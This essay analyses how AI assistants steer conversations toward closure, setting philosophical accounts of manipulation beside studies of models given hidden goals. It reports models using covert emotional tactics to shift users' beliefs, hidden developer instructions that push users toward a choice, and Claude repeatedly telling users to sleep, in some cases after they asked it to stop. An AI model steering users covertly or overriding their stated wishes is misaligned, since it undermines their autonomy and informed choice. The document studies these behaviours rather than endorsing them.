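# When AI assistants steer conversations toward closure: help, manipulation and deference to the user

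## What it means to steer a conversation toward closure

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that use large language models to converse with people in ordinary language. People use them to write code, look things up and get advice about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a sample of a million Claude conversations from spring 2026 sought personal guidance, and about a quarter of those concerned work and careers. What an assistant asks, offers, omits or repeats influences where the conversation goes. This influence is conversational steering, and much of it pushes toward closure, which means settling the conversation or a question within it.

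Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city. The pay is better, but her partner would rather stay, and the employer wants an answer by Friday. Late on Tuesday evening, after going back and forth for forty minutes, she asks an AI assistant whether she should take the job. The assistant might reply that she has covered the same ground several times, that it is late, and that she would be better off setting the decision aside for the night. It might instead give two reasons to move and offer to draft the acceptance letter. Or it might tell her that the new job is plainly better, that she seems to know this already, and that she should say yes.

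Each of these replies steers toward a different kind of closure. Suggesting that they stop for tonight would end the conversation but leave the decision open. Offering to draft the letter proposes a next step and treats the decision as made, though she has not made it. Pushing for a yes seeks her agreement, which would settle the question even if she and the assistant kept talking.

An assistant can also steer the other way and keep a conversation open when the user is ready to finish. It could tell the woman that most people overlook one thing about moving cities, then wait for her to ask what it is. Prolonging a conversation raises the same problem as closing it, because in both cases the assistant sets the course instead of the user. The alternative to both is deference, which means letting the user decide the goal, the pace and when to end.

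Sometimes a single sentence both proposes a next step and makes the conversation harder to leave. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* is one user's account of replies that kept ending with an offer of further work. The writer wanted to get on with other things but felt rude leaving a question unanswered, even one from a machine. Turning off a setting for follow-up suggestions did not help at first.

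### Who leads a conversation

*Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (Whittaker and Stenton, 1988) proposed rules for deciding which speaker controls a conversation at a given moment, decades before chatbots became common. A speaker who asks a question or gives a command usually has control, while one who only answers does not. A bare "yes" or "uh-huh" hands control to the other speaker, since whoever says it has passed up the chance to add anything. By these rules, the woman leads when she asks about the job, and she still leads if the assistant simply answers. If the assistant answers and then asks whether to draft the letter, it takes control, and it keeps control when she says "OK".

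Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, distinguished shifts in control that the speakers negotiate from shifts in which one speaker seizes control without the other's acceptance. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* separates taking the lead in developing a plan from taking the lead in choosing what to talk about. An assistant that asks how the woman's partner feels changes the topic but not her plan, whereas the draft letter advances the plan.

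Leading a conversation is not in itself improper. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) reports that Walker and Whittaker found expert and client shared control almost equally in advisory conversations between people, such as financial consultations and technical support calls. They studied only 24 transcripts, from four datasets and two types of dialogue, but their finding suggests that a good human adviser steers a fair amount.

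In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed 138,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by 300 users, who had obtained them under European data protection law. They counted a follow-up question or a request for information at the end of a reply as an attempt to steer, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether the user's next message went along with it. Users followed the assistant's direction in 18.3% of turns and did not follow it in 24.6%. The other 57.1% contained no attempt to steer. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

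GPT-4o's steering labels matched the human annotators' only 75% of the time, but the rise is large enough to hold up despite a good deal of measurement error. Conversations with steering in them also grew longer over the period, which gave people more chances to follow a suggestion. A bigger limitation is that the measure covers only part of steering. It would miss a reply that tells the woman to go to bed, or one that leaves out the case for staying, because neither asks her anything. A suggestion that someone followed may also have been a good one. People who treated ChatGPT as an adviser were fairly resistant, following a suggestion in 25.3% of conversations, compared with 42.3% for those who treated it as a companion.

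### Messages, hidden instructions and training

Steering can come from the messages an assistant receives and from how companies train it. The model works from a list of messages. One message by one party is a turn, and a multi-turn conversation has several from each. (Karnam and colleagues count a prompt and its reply together as one turn.) Besides messages from the user and the assistant, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, provides for system messages, which OpenAI adds, and developer messages, which come from whoever built the product on the model. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know these messages exist and that "their goals may not align with the developer's goals". When a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, the developer's normally prevails, within limits that OpenAI sets. So if the woman were using an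 assistant on a recruitment firm's website, the firm might have told it to get candidates to accept, and she would have no way of seeing that instruction.

Some of these instructions deal with closure directly. Claude's website and apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a standing text that supplies facts such as the date and encourages certain behaviours, according to Anthropic's *system prompts*. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes the rule that when users indicate they are ready to finish, Claude "doesn't ask them to stay or try to elicit another turn". Anthropic is unusually open in publishing these prompts, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, concluded that it leaves crucial portions unpublished. When he asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end a conversation,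 it described rules absent from the public version.

In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 hidden goals, such as steering the user to a particular option, sustaining the dialogue or increasing the user's dependence. Models with these goals tended to turn to covert emotional tactics, but in some cases the change in tactics did not lower users' resistance.

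Instructions act on a model that training has already shaped. A language model first learns to continue text, and its developer then trains it to play the assistant in conversations. In preference training, human or model raters score its replies, and the scores determine a reward, a number that training pushes the model to increase. If raters happen to like a certain way of ending a reply, the model will use it more often. In one version Anthropic describes, Claude wrote two replies to each of a set of invented requests for relationship advice, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles.

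Much of the testing also relies on language models, which act as simulated users in test conversations. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, the simulated caller has a goal and instructions to stay on task. It may hang up when the agent has resolved the request, when the agent says goodbye, or after at least five turns in a row without progress. This design is sensible for testing a booking line, but less useful for finding out when real people would leave, because the researchers wrote the reasons for leaving in advance.

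Without such a script, simulated users may rarely leave. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict when users would drop out of 735 dialogues. It predicted a departure in only 15.3% of its decisions. Adjusting the model's internal activity raised that figure to 52.7%, but the model identified the right moment no more than 2.6% of the time at any setting. Any test of how an assistant handles endings must account for this weakness.

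When a model judge scores replies against written criteria, the scores depend heavily on how those criteria are worded. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) looks for tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Its list includes cliffhangers, remarks meant to make users feel guilty for having been away, and "Feel free to reach out anytime", which many people would consider ordinary politeness. One such phrase is enough for the judge to flag a reply, so a high score could reflect either serious pressure on users or just a habit of friendly sign-offs.

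### Why some steering is unavoidable, and much of it wanted

When a reply ends abruptly, the user has to work out whether the matter is finished. Microsoft's *End conversations gracefully* advises designers to have the system ask whether the user is done, because this is the most accurate way to find out. Google's *Endings* tells designers to let the user decide when a conversation should end and to honour phrases like "I'm done", but also to look for chances to offer more help once a request is complete. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but offering more help just as someone is about to leave also gives them a reason to stay.

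Having to send messages gives an assistant openings to steer. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) reports 288 runs in which one language model played the user and another assisted with a task. The researchers traced each requirement, a condition the finished work had to meet, to the model that introduced it. The assistant directly contributed 42.9% of the requirements when it had to send a message before every action, and 24.5% when it could act without comment. The researchers attribute the difference to the compulsory messages, each of which gave the assistant an occasion to set out a plan or propose a next step. Both parties were models, so the figures may not apply to people, but the mechanism does not seem to depend on the user being a model.

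Questions also narrow what comes next. The economist Martino Banchio, writing for Bocconi University, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for a restaurant recommendation. The assistant asks whether she prefers meat or fish, whether she wants somewhere elegant or informal, and then what her budget is. Each question is reasonable, but together they rule out most of the city's restaurants.

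Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026), in *Controlling the Conversation*, turn this observation into a mathematical model. An assistant with a private objective repeatedly divides the options into groups, and each time the user picks the group whose average value to her is highest. The assistant does not know her preferences. They measure how far it falls short, by its own objective, of an assistant that knows everything. The best policy is to propose candidates one at a time, in a partly random order, until she accepts one. With *n* options, this keeps the shortfall, called regret, to 1/(*n* − 1), which is one half for three options and about one hundredth for a hundred. With many options, the assistant therefore loses very little by not knowing what the user wants, even though she makes every choice herself. As Banchio points out, an assistant with this power leads her to the best restaurant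 if its interests match hers and somewhere else if they do not.

People often want this kind of narrowing. *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (2011) describes conversational recommendation as a series of questions, most of them meant to eliminate options, and notes that thinking about the answers can help people understand what they want. A booking clerk has to ask for a date, and a tutor has to choose at least some of the pupil's exercises. Nurses interviewed for *Views of Hospital Nurses and Nursing Students on Nursing Engagement* described using open questions to let patients talk freely and focused questions to limit the range of the reply. A triage nurse needs focused questions when a patient can say only that she feels uncomfortable.

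Small differences in wording can determine whether patients mention a concern. Patients come to a primary care visit with about three concerns, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but an opening such as "What can I do for you today?" often draws out just one. *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps* notes that asking about remaining concerns at the end of the visit can make patients much more satisfied, but the way the doctor asks may discourage them from raising anything new.

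Assistants can also ask questions to get people to say more, and *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) argues that seeking context this way is beneficial. The paper compares two assistants by sorting users' messages into types, including answers to the assistant's clarifying questions, changes of subject and questions about a next step. In its instructions for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instead tells Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. Both approaches steer the conversation, because an early question directs the user's attention and an early answer relies on the assistant's guess about what the user meant.

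Invitations to follow up are harder to classify. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot were much more satisfied than a control group, by 0.86 standard deviations. The study lists follow-up questions, explicit goals and an invitation to future follow-up among the likely active ingredients. Yet the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* treats prompts to try something and report back as a warning sign of an attempt to hook the user.

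The wording of a reply seldom shows whether its steering is helpful. Advice to stop for tonight may suit a tired woman who has until Friday, but it would be a nuisance if her deadline were midnight. The draft letter saves her an hour if she has already decided. A push to say yes might be what a frank friend would offer, or the assistant might be following a recruiter's instruction that she cannot see. If the push bypasses her judgement, it may be manipulation, a term with several rival definitions.

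## When steering becomes manipulation

Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means giving a person relevant reasons and evidence to weigh, and coercion means leaving her only one acceptable option. An assistant that compares the two salaries for the woman with the job offer is trying to persuade her. Her present employer would be coercing her if it told her to transfer to the other city or lose her job. Much of what an assistant might do to get her to say yes fits neither description, and philosophers disagree about how much of it is manipulation.

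Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) sorts philosophers' accounts of manipulation into three groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Others think it tricks people into making a mistake. A third group thinks it pressures people to give in, as a child does by nagging.

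### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if it defeats assumptions she can usually rely on. It can be open even if she doesn't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there, so it does not manipulate them. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated by the same picture. Likewise, the woman can read every word of a message urging her to say yes and still be wrong about whom the assistant is working for.

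The only strictly necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is intentionally hidden. Manipulators usually hide their influence by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, and the practice is more worrying when they target a particular person's weaknesses. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three authors, includes targeting and exploiting weaknesses in its definition of online manipulation. In one of their examples, Uber drivers who tried to log off might see a message saying they were $10 short of making $330. The figure was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal.

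Under this definition, whether influence is manipulative does not depend on whether it benefits the person. Suppose you love martinis but should not drink. If your friends openly tempt you by showing you the finest ones, they are not manipulating you. If other friends post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know you will see them, and you decide to stay sober, they have manipulated you, even though you agree that you should not drink.

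Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation has occurred only if the influence affected the decision, which outsiders can rarely establish. They therefore focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This notion is more useful for judging an assistant because a tester can assess its replies without knowing what the user did next.

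### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle's own early account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), defines acting manipulatively, without mentioning hiding, as trying to make someone fall short of the ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones. Her desires match her view of what she has most reason to do. Her emotions suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it.

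In one of his examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be planning layoffs, because he expects her to give in more easily if she is anxious. What he says is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. The same reminder might be good advice for the woman with the job offer, because the security of her current job is relevant to whether she should leave it.

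Noggle judges manipulation by what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person, even if the influencer is mistaken. He compares this to lying, which depends on whether speakers believe what they say. On this view, a sincere adviser who is pushy, or who does not respect a person's right to reject advice, can be criticized but is not manipulating anyone. The drawback is that an observer has to know what the influencer was thinking. Noggle concedes that this is very hard to establish about strangers, and it is harder still to establish about a language model.

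Nagging is also a problem for this account, because it doesn't have to give the target a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's more recent answer, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such pressure leads people to make another kind of mistake, which is to act against their own better judgement. If the woman says yes only to stop the assistant asking, while still thinking that she should stay, she has made that mistake.

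### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often open. In a case he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She knows what he is doing, feels guilty and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues would reply that she has simply acted on bad reasons or, if she could not resist, that he has coerced her.

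Klenk's second argument does not depend on examples. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is no longer manipulating her once she notices what he is doing, even though he has done the same thing. Whether he manipulated her would depend on how alert she was. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would also suggest that victims are partly at fault for not noticing it.

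Klenk's own definition looks only at the influencer. A person acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

- the person aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
- the person disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A meditation app's notifications are not manipulative if the company chose them to show users why they might want to meditate, but they are if it chose them to increase use of the app no matter what. Klenk originally called this attitude carelessness. In a later essay, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he now calls it indifference because "carelessness" suggested lazy people, and many manipulators plan with great care.

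The definition covers most selling and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this. He uses "manipulative" as a descriptive term and leaves open whether a given act of manipulation is wrong.

### Four marks of manipulation by AI systems

It is hard to know what even another person is thinking, so researchers who study AI systems have looked for signs of manipulation that they might be able to measure. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

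A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to their effects and on to its reward. If a path runs from the actions to the reward through some feature of the user, the system has an incentive to control that feature. For example, if users give higher ratings once they feel a question is settled, a path runs from the assistant's reply, through that feeling, to the rating. The assistant then has an incentive to make users feel that the question is settled, even if it never acts on that incentive.

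A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to judge harm by asking whether she would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

They do not offer these marks as a checklist, because each one causes problems in a definition. An incentive does not prove manipulation, and a randomly initialised system could in principle behave manipulatively without one. If the definition leaves out harm, software that picks a pupil's maths exercises might count as manipulating her, since it is built to change what she believes. If the definition includes harm, someone has to decide what would have been better for the person being influenced. For the woman with the job offer, that could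 take years to find out, and the answer would depend on how much her salary matters compared with her partner's wishes.

Carroll and colleagues think an influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They call it persuasion if the person knows about the influence and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but does not agree.

### Three versions of the job offer

The accounts lead to different conclusions when the details of the job offer change. In one version, the woman is using the recruitment firm's assistant, which has hidden instructions to get her to accept. It emphasizes Friday's deadline, doesn't mention her partner and tells her that she already knows the answer.

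In another version, the assistant hides nothing. It tells her that it wants her to accept, and it asks again each time she says "not yet".

The last version is kinder. The developer has told the assistant to get tired users to rest before big decisions, without telling them that it is doing so. The assistant works true remarks about tiredness and judgement into its answers until stopping for the night seems to the user like her own idea.

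| Account | Recruiter's hidden push | Open, relentless push | Hidden push to rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulation | Not manipulation, because she can see it | Manipulation, although it helps her |
| Noggle | Manipulation, because it hides relevant facts | Manipulation only if it aims to make her act against her own judgement | Not manipulation, because it points her to relevant truths |
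| Klenk | Manipulation | Manipulation, if it goes on whether or not it gives her reasons | Depends on whether the developer wanted to show her a reason to rest |
| Carroll and colleagues | All four marks, if she would have been better off staying | Coercion if she does not assent | Covert and intended, but probably harmless |

"Coercion" seems the wrong word for the open push, since the woman can close the window and lose nothing. Klenk's verdict is closer to ordinary usage, in which nagging is a form of manipulation. But the case would be different if the assistant offered a new and relevant reason each time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who keeps offering rational arguments after hearing that they are unwelcome goes too far but does not seem to be manipulating. An assistant can therefore fail to respect a refusal without manipulating anyone.

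The hidden push to rest raises a different problem because its aim is good. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some cases the researchers had given the model a hidden aim. Harmful aims moved people's beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, while helpful aims produced no detectable shift in that direction.

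Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with the helpful positions, or were neutral about them. If so, the developer gains little by hiding the advice to rest, since the woman would probably accept it if the assistant openly told her to sleep on it. The experiment cannot settle this, because it did not compare hidden helpful aims with the same aims stated openly.

### The central argument

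For all their differences, these accounts support a short argument about assistants:

1. An influence is manipulative if it would fail once the user noticed it or weighed the reasons.
2. Some pushes toward closure work only because the user does not do this.
3. Therefore, some pushes toward closure are manipulative.

The first premise's point about noticing comes from the hidden-influence account, and its point about reasons is closer to Noggle and Klenk. The premise describes one way an influence can be manipulative and allows for others, so a guilt trip that works even when the person notices it is not a counterexample.

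This test needs some care, though, because people sometimes resist when they feel pushed, and then even excellent advice fails. The failure should count only if it comes from understanding what the push is for or how it works, not from irritation. Some harmless influences would also stop working if explained, such as a joke meant to take a nervous person's mind off an interview. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen counts many such kindnesses as manipulation and denies that manipulation is typically bad. Anyone who agrees with him can accept that these influences are manipulation but must still ask which of them are wrong.

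In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a claim close to the second premise. In their experiment, 488 people in the United States asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, sending it seven to ten messages each. After three turns, about half began to see notices that named the assistant's tactics, highlighted the wording that used them and explained the assistant's aim. People who saw no notices moved an average of 15.3 points toward that aim on a 100-point scale. Those who saw them moved 3.3 points, so making the steering explicit removed 78% of its effect.

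Some of that drop may come from general distrust. The notices told people that the assistant was manipulative, which might make them discount good advice too. Smith and colleagues did not attach the same notices to an honest assistant, which would have shown how much of the drop came from distrust. Still, the difference is large, and the second premise requires only that some pushes work this way. It does not cover how often assistants make such pushes when nobody has given them a harmful aim.

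### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a language model has no intentions and so cannot manipulate anyone. This is a serious problem for Noggle's early account and for Susser and colleagues' account, since both require intent. If a recruiter wrote the hidden instruction, the recruiter supplies the intent. The case is harder when nobody chose the habit and the model acquired it because training happened to reward it.

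Carroll and colleagues designed their definition of intent for such cases. It requires a systematic pattern of behaviour directed at some result. They stress that the definition implies nothing about a model's mind or moral status and does not excuse the model's designers. One approach they discuss is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. Suppose testers tell the assistant that the woman's partner is now happy to move, then that the salary has fallen, then that the deadline has passed. If the assistant finds a new argument for accepting every time, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

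Even among people, manipulation may not require a plan to deceive. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what one wants and be reckless about the means. A developer who rewards a model for getting users to agree, and never checks how it does so, seems to fit that description.

Klenk goes further and suggests that any influence machines have on people may be manipulative, because most machines cannot grasp causes, let alone reasons. That premise is hard to defend for current models. His view would also make a plain comparison of two salaries manipulative if an assistant gave it, which is hard to believe.

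A second objection is that influence is unavoidable. The assistant has to mention either the salary or the partner first, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of survival or death. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and cannot help bumping into other passengers. He uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. Similarly, the assistant must put something first, but it does not have to choose the order most likely to get a yes.

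The objection does succeed against anyone who counts all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a pupil can ask a system to influence her so that she learns more mathematics, and the system would be useless if it did not.

A user's freedom to ignore the push does not rule out manipulation, because people who are being manipulated usually have that freedom. It shows only that nobody coerced them. The woman cannot allow for the recruiter's interests if she does not know that a recruiter is involved. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, both groups were equally free to disregard the assistant, yet those who did not know what the assistant was doing moved much further. In the pilot interviews, one participant recalled feeling that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

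The objection is stronger against an open push. Susser and colleagues accept it in that case because a person who can see an influence can take it into account. But ignoring someone can be awkward, even when you are free to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. The TechRadar writer who felt rude leaving ChatGPT's questions unanswered felt a milder form of the same pressure.

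### The test in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a much narrower test than any of the philosophers do. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or social or economic situation.

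The ban has applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret it. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects a person's autonomy.

The Act covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so intent matters less than the word "purposefully" suggests. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, recommends judging whether a technique is purposeful by its incentives, intent and covertness. Intent here means a systematic pattern rather than an accident, so behaviour that a model learned in training could qualify.

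The requirement of significant harm rules out far more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested a Google model on about 10,000 people, distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is done when someone's reasoning is undermined, whatever the result. Outcome harm is a bad result for that person, and the Act requires harm of this kind. The recruiter's push might meet the test if the woman gave up her home and relationship for a job that went badly, but the hidden push to rest almost certainly would not.

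Much steering toward closure harms a user very little on any one occasion. Akbulut and colleagues note that small individual harms can add up to a large one across society. They also recommend measuring process harm because a developer can observe a model's tactics before releasing it, when no outcomes exist yet.

### Four questions to ask of a push toward closure

Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case of manipulation. Barnhill suggests that for practical purposes it is often better to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the accusation and ask whether that feature is a problem. The accounts above contain four such features, and each can be put as a question.

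1. Whose goal does the push serve? It may serve the user, the company that runs the assistant, or a score that the model learned to raise in training. A company can profit from perfectly good advice, so a commercial motive proves nothing by itself, but it is a reason to look harder at the other answers.

2. Would the push survive being made explicit? Imagine that the assistant had to add a sentence saying what it was trying to get the user to do, and why. "I think you should sleep on this, because you seem tired" would probably work just as well. "You should say yes, because the recruiter wants you to" probably would not.

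3. Does it give reasons? They have to be reasons for this user that bear on this decision. The size of the salary is one. Telling the woman that she already knows the answer is not, though it may sound like encouragement.

4. Does it stop when refused? An assistant can reasonably mention an important fact that the user has overlooked, even after she has said no. If it only repeats the request, it is relying on her getting tired of refusing. This question applies to open pressure as well as hidden influence, and an assistant can fail it while being completely honest about what it wants.

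## Telling users to stop

When the assistant tells the woman with the job offer to set the decision aside for tonight, it proposes to end the conversation for her own good. People do this for each other too, but a person who wants to stop talking usually checks first whether the other person is ready.

### How people end conversations

Taking turns doesn't bring a conversation to an end, because whenever one speaker finishes, the other may start. *Opening up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973), a study of recorded everyday conversations, points out that falling silent doesn't work either, because the other person may take the silence for anger. Both speakers have to reach a point, at the same time, where neither expects the other to go on.

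An exchange of goodbyes solves part of this problem. It takes two because the second shows that the other person has understood the first and agrees to stop. But a sudden goodbye leaves no room for anything the other person was waiting to bring up, so people usually lead up to it. One of them says "well" or "OK" and adds nothing, which lets the other choose any subject. If the other just says "OK" too, the two can start saying goodbye. Otherwise the conversation continues, sometimes for a long time. In one 85-page transcript, the first of these signals came on page 20.

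Despite the signals, conversations seldom end when people want them to. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and his colleagues examined 932 conversations in two studies. In the first, 806 people answered an online survey about whether and when they had felt ready for their latest conversation to end. Most had been talking with a partner, relative or friend. Mastroianni's own account, *Do conversations end when people want them to?* in Experimental History, reports that 17% said the conversation ended when they first felt ready, 48% said it went on too long, and 34% never felt ready. On average, the length people wanted differed from the actual length by seven minutes, or 56% of the conversation.

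In the second study, 252 strangers talked in pairs in a laboratory for between one and 45 minutes. Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) reports that only about 2% of these conversations ended when both people wanted, and 30% when at least one did. In 46%, both people had wanted to stop sooner, and in 10%, both had wanted to continue. People's estimates of how long their partner wanted to talk were off by about 64%.

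A reply in The Conversation (2021) called the 2% figure a cause for celebration because people in the other 98% of conversations were cooperating until they could part politely. That may explain why they stayed, but it's hard to see what anyone gained when both people wanted to leave. *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor* (Schroeder, 2021) made the better objection that a wish to stop may pass, and people who leave early may miss something they would have enjoyed. The researchers asked when people first felt ready to leave, so they would have counted a moment's boredom as a wish to leave.

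Users can leave an assistant without going through any of this. The woman can close the window in the middle of an exchange without offending anyone, so an assistant rarely needs to help users leave, though some, like the TechRadar writer, might welcome it. Giving users a chance to raise something else is more important. "Anything else?" does this, though it can also delay a goodbye, while "Go to sleep" leaves them only to obey or object. The assistant also has less information than the strangers in the laboratory, who met in person and still guessed badly.

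### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In the spring of 2026, many people complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found hundreds of such reports on Reddit, some months old. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) traced the habit back to at least March and found it in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

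Sometimes Claude wrote only "get some rest", but it often repeated itself. It told one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Another user, writing code late at night, complained of "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a tool they relied on for work. Some users found the messages thoughtful. Of those who asked Claude to stop or added a standing instruction in the settings, some said that it obeyed and others said that it carried on.

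Claude also got the time wrong. One user said that at about 8:30 a.m. it often told them to rest and promised to continue "in the morning". Anthropic's system prompt supplies the date when a conversation begins, but a model working from text alone cannot determine whether the next message arrived a minute later or after a night's sleep.

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude's habit of telling users to go to sleep was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Claude was "often wrong" about this and could be "too coddling at times". He does not explain in these remarks why Claude does it.

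### What might explain it

Jan Liphardt, a professor of bioengineering at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may simply have been repeating a phrase from similar situations in its training text. This would explain the mistakes about the time. As Noqta suggests, a long struggle with a programming problem looks like an all-nighter whatever the time, and advice to get some sleep naturally follows. But other companies presumably train their models on similar text, so this does not explain why the complaints were about Claude.

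Anthropic's preference training might explain why Claude tells users to stop, since it also rewards replies that fit the company's idea of Claude's character. When Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more against users, it found the result could feel excessive. An attempt to make Claude considerate could have overshot in the same way. PCWorld compares the habit to ChatGPT's former habit of bringing up goblins, which OpenAI traced to instructions for a "nerdy" personality that carried over into the training of later models. OpenAI has since retired that personality.

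Leo Derikiants, who runs the AI research company Mind Simulation Lab, suggested that hidden instructions might be responsible. The evidence for this is thin. Anthropic published its prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which came before the models people complained about. The section on users' wellbeing in those prompts tells Claude to avoid encouraging self-destructive behaviour and does not mention sleep or breaks. But the prompts also tell Claude that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of a user's message in long conversations, because Claude can forget its instructions. Noqta blames both these reminders and the wellbeing section.

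The rule in Claude's system prompt against asking users to stay came too late to have started the bedtime messages. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) shows that the rule was new in April. The messages had begun by March. The rule also doesn't cover users who want to carry on. A simple test would be to run the same long conversations without Anthropic's system prompt or reminders, as developers can do. If Claude still told people to sleep, the cause would have to be in the model.

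Derikiants also suggested that the messages might be a way of managing a nearly full context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A model close to that limit might start producing phrases that wrap up the conversation. RTTNews describes the suggestions as coming after long chats, which fits this explanation, but Noqta reports one after a brief afternoon session. Long conversations are also more likely to be about hard problems and to run late. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to count how often the messages appear in easy and difficult conversations of the same length.

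The theory most suspicious of Anthropic is that it wanted to save computing power. Demand for Claude had caused several outages that year, according to RTTNews, so the company had a motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks the theory unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person has used it, and because Anthropic had just arranged to get much more capacity from SpaceXAI. Neither reason is decisive, since a company could train a model to cut all long conversations short without giving it usage data, and a recent deal shows little about the company's needs in March. But Anthropic can limit how many messages people send, which saves far more computing power than telling them to go to bed, especially as they may well reply to argue.

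Training is the most likely source of the habit, and the reminders may make it worse. Anthropic does not appear to have published a cause or announced a fix since May, although it has released several new models.

### Reminders and endings by design

Companies have also deliberately prompted users to stop. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. Claude now has reminders that users control. Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* explains that people can choose to receive one every 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or every few hours. They can also set quiet hours, which can vary by day, and dismiss any of these prompts.

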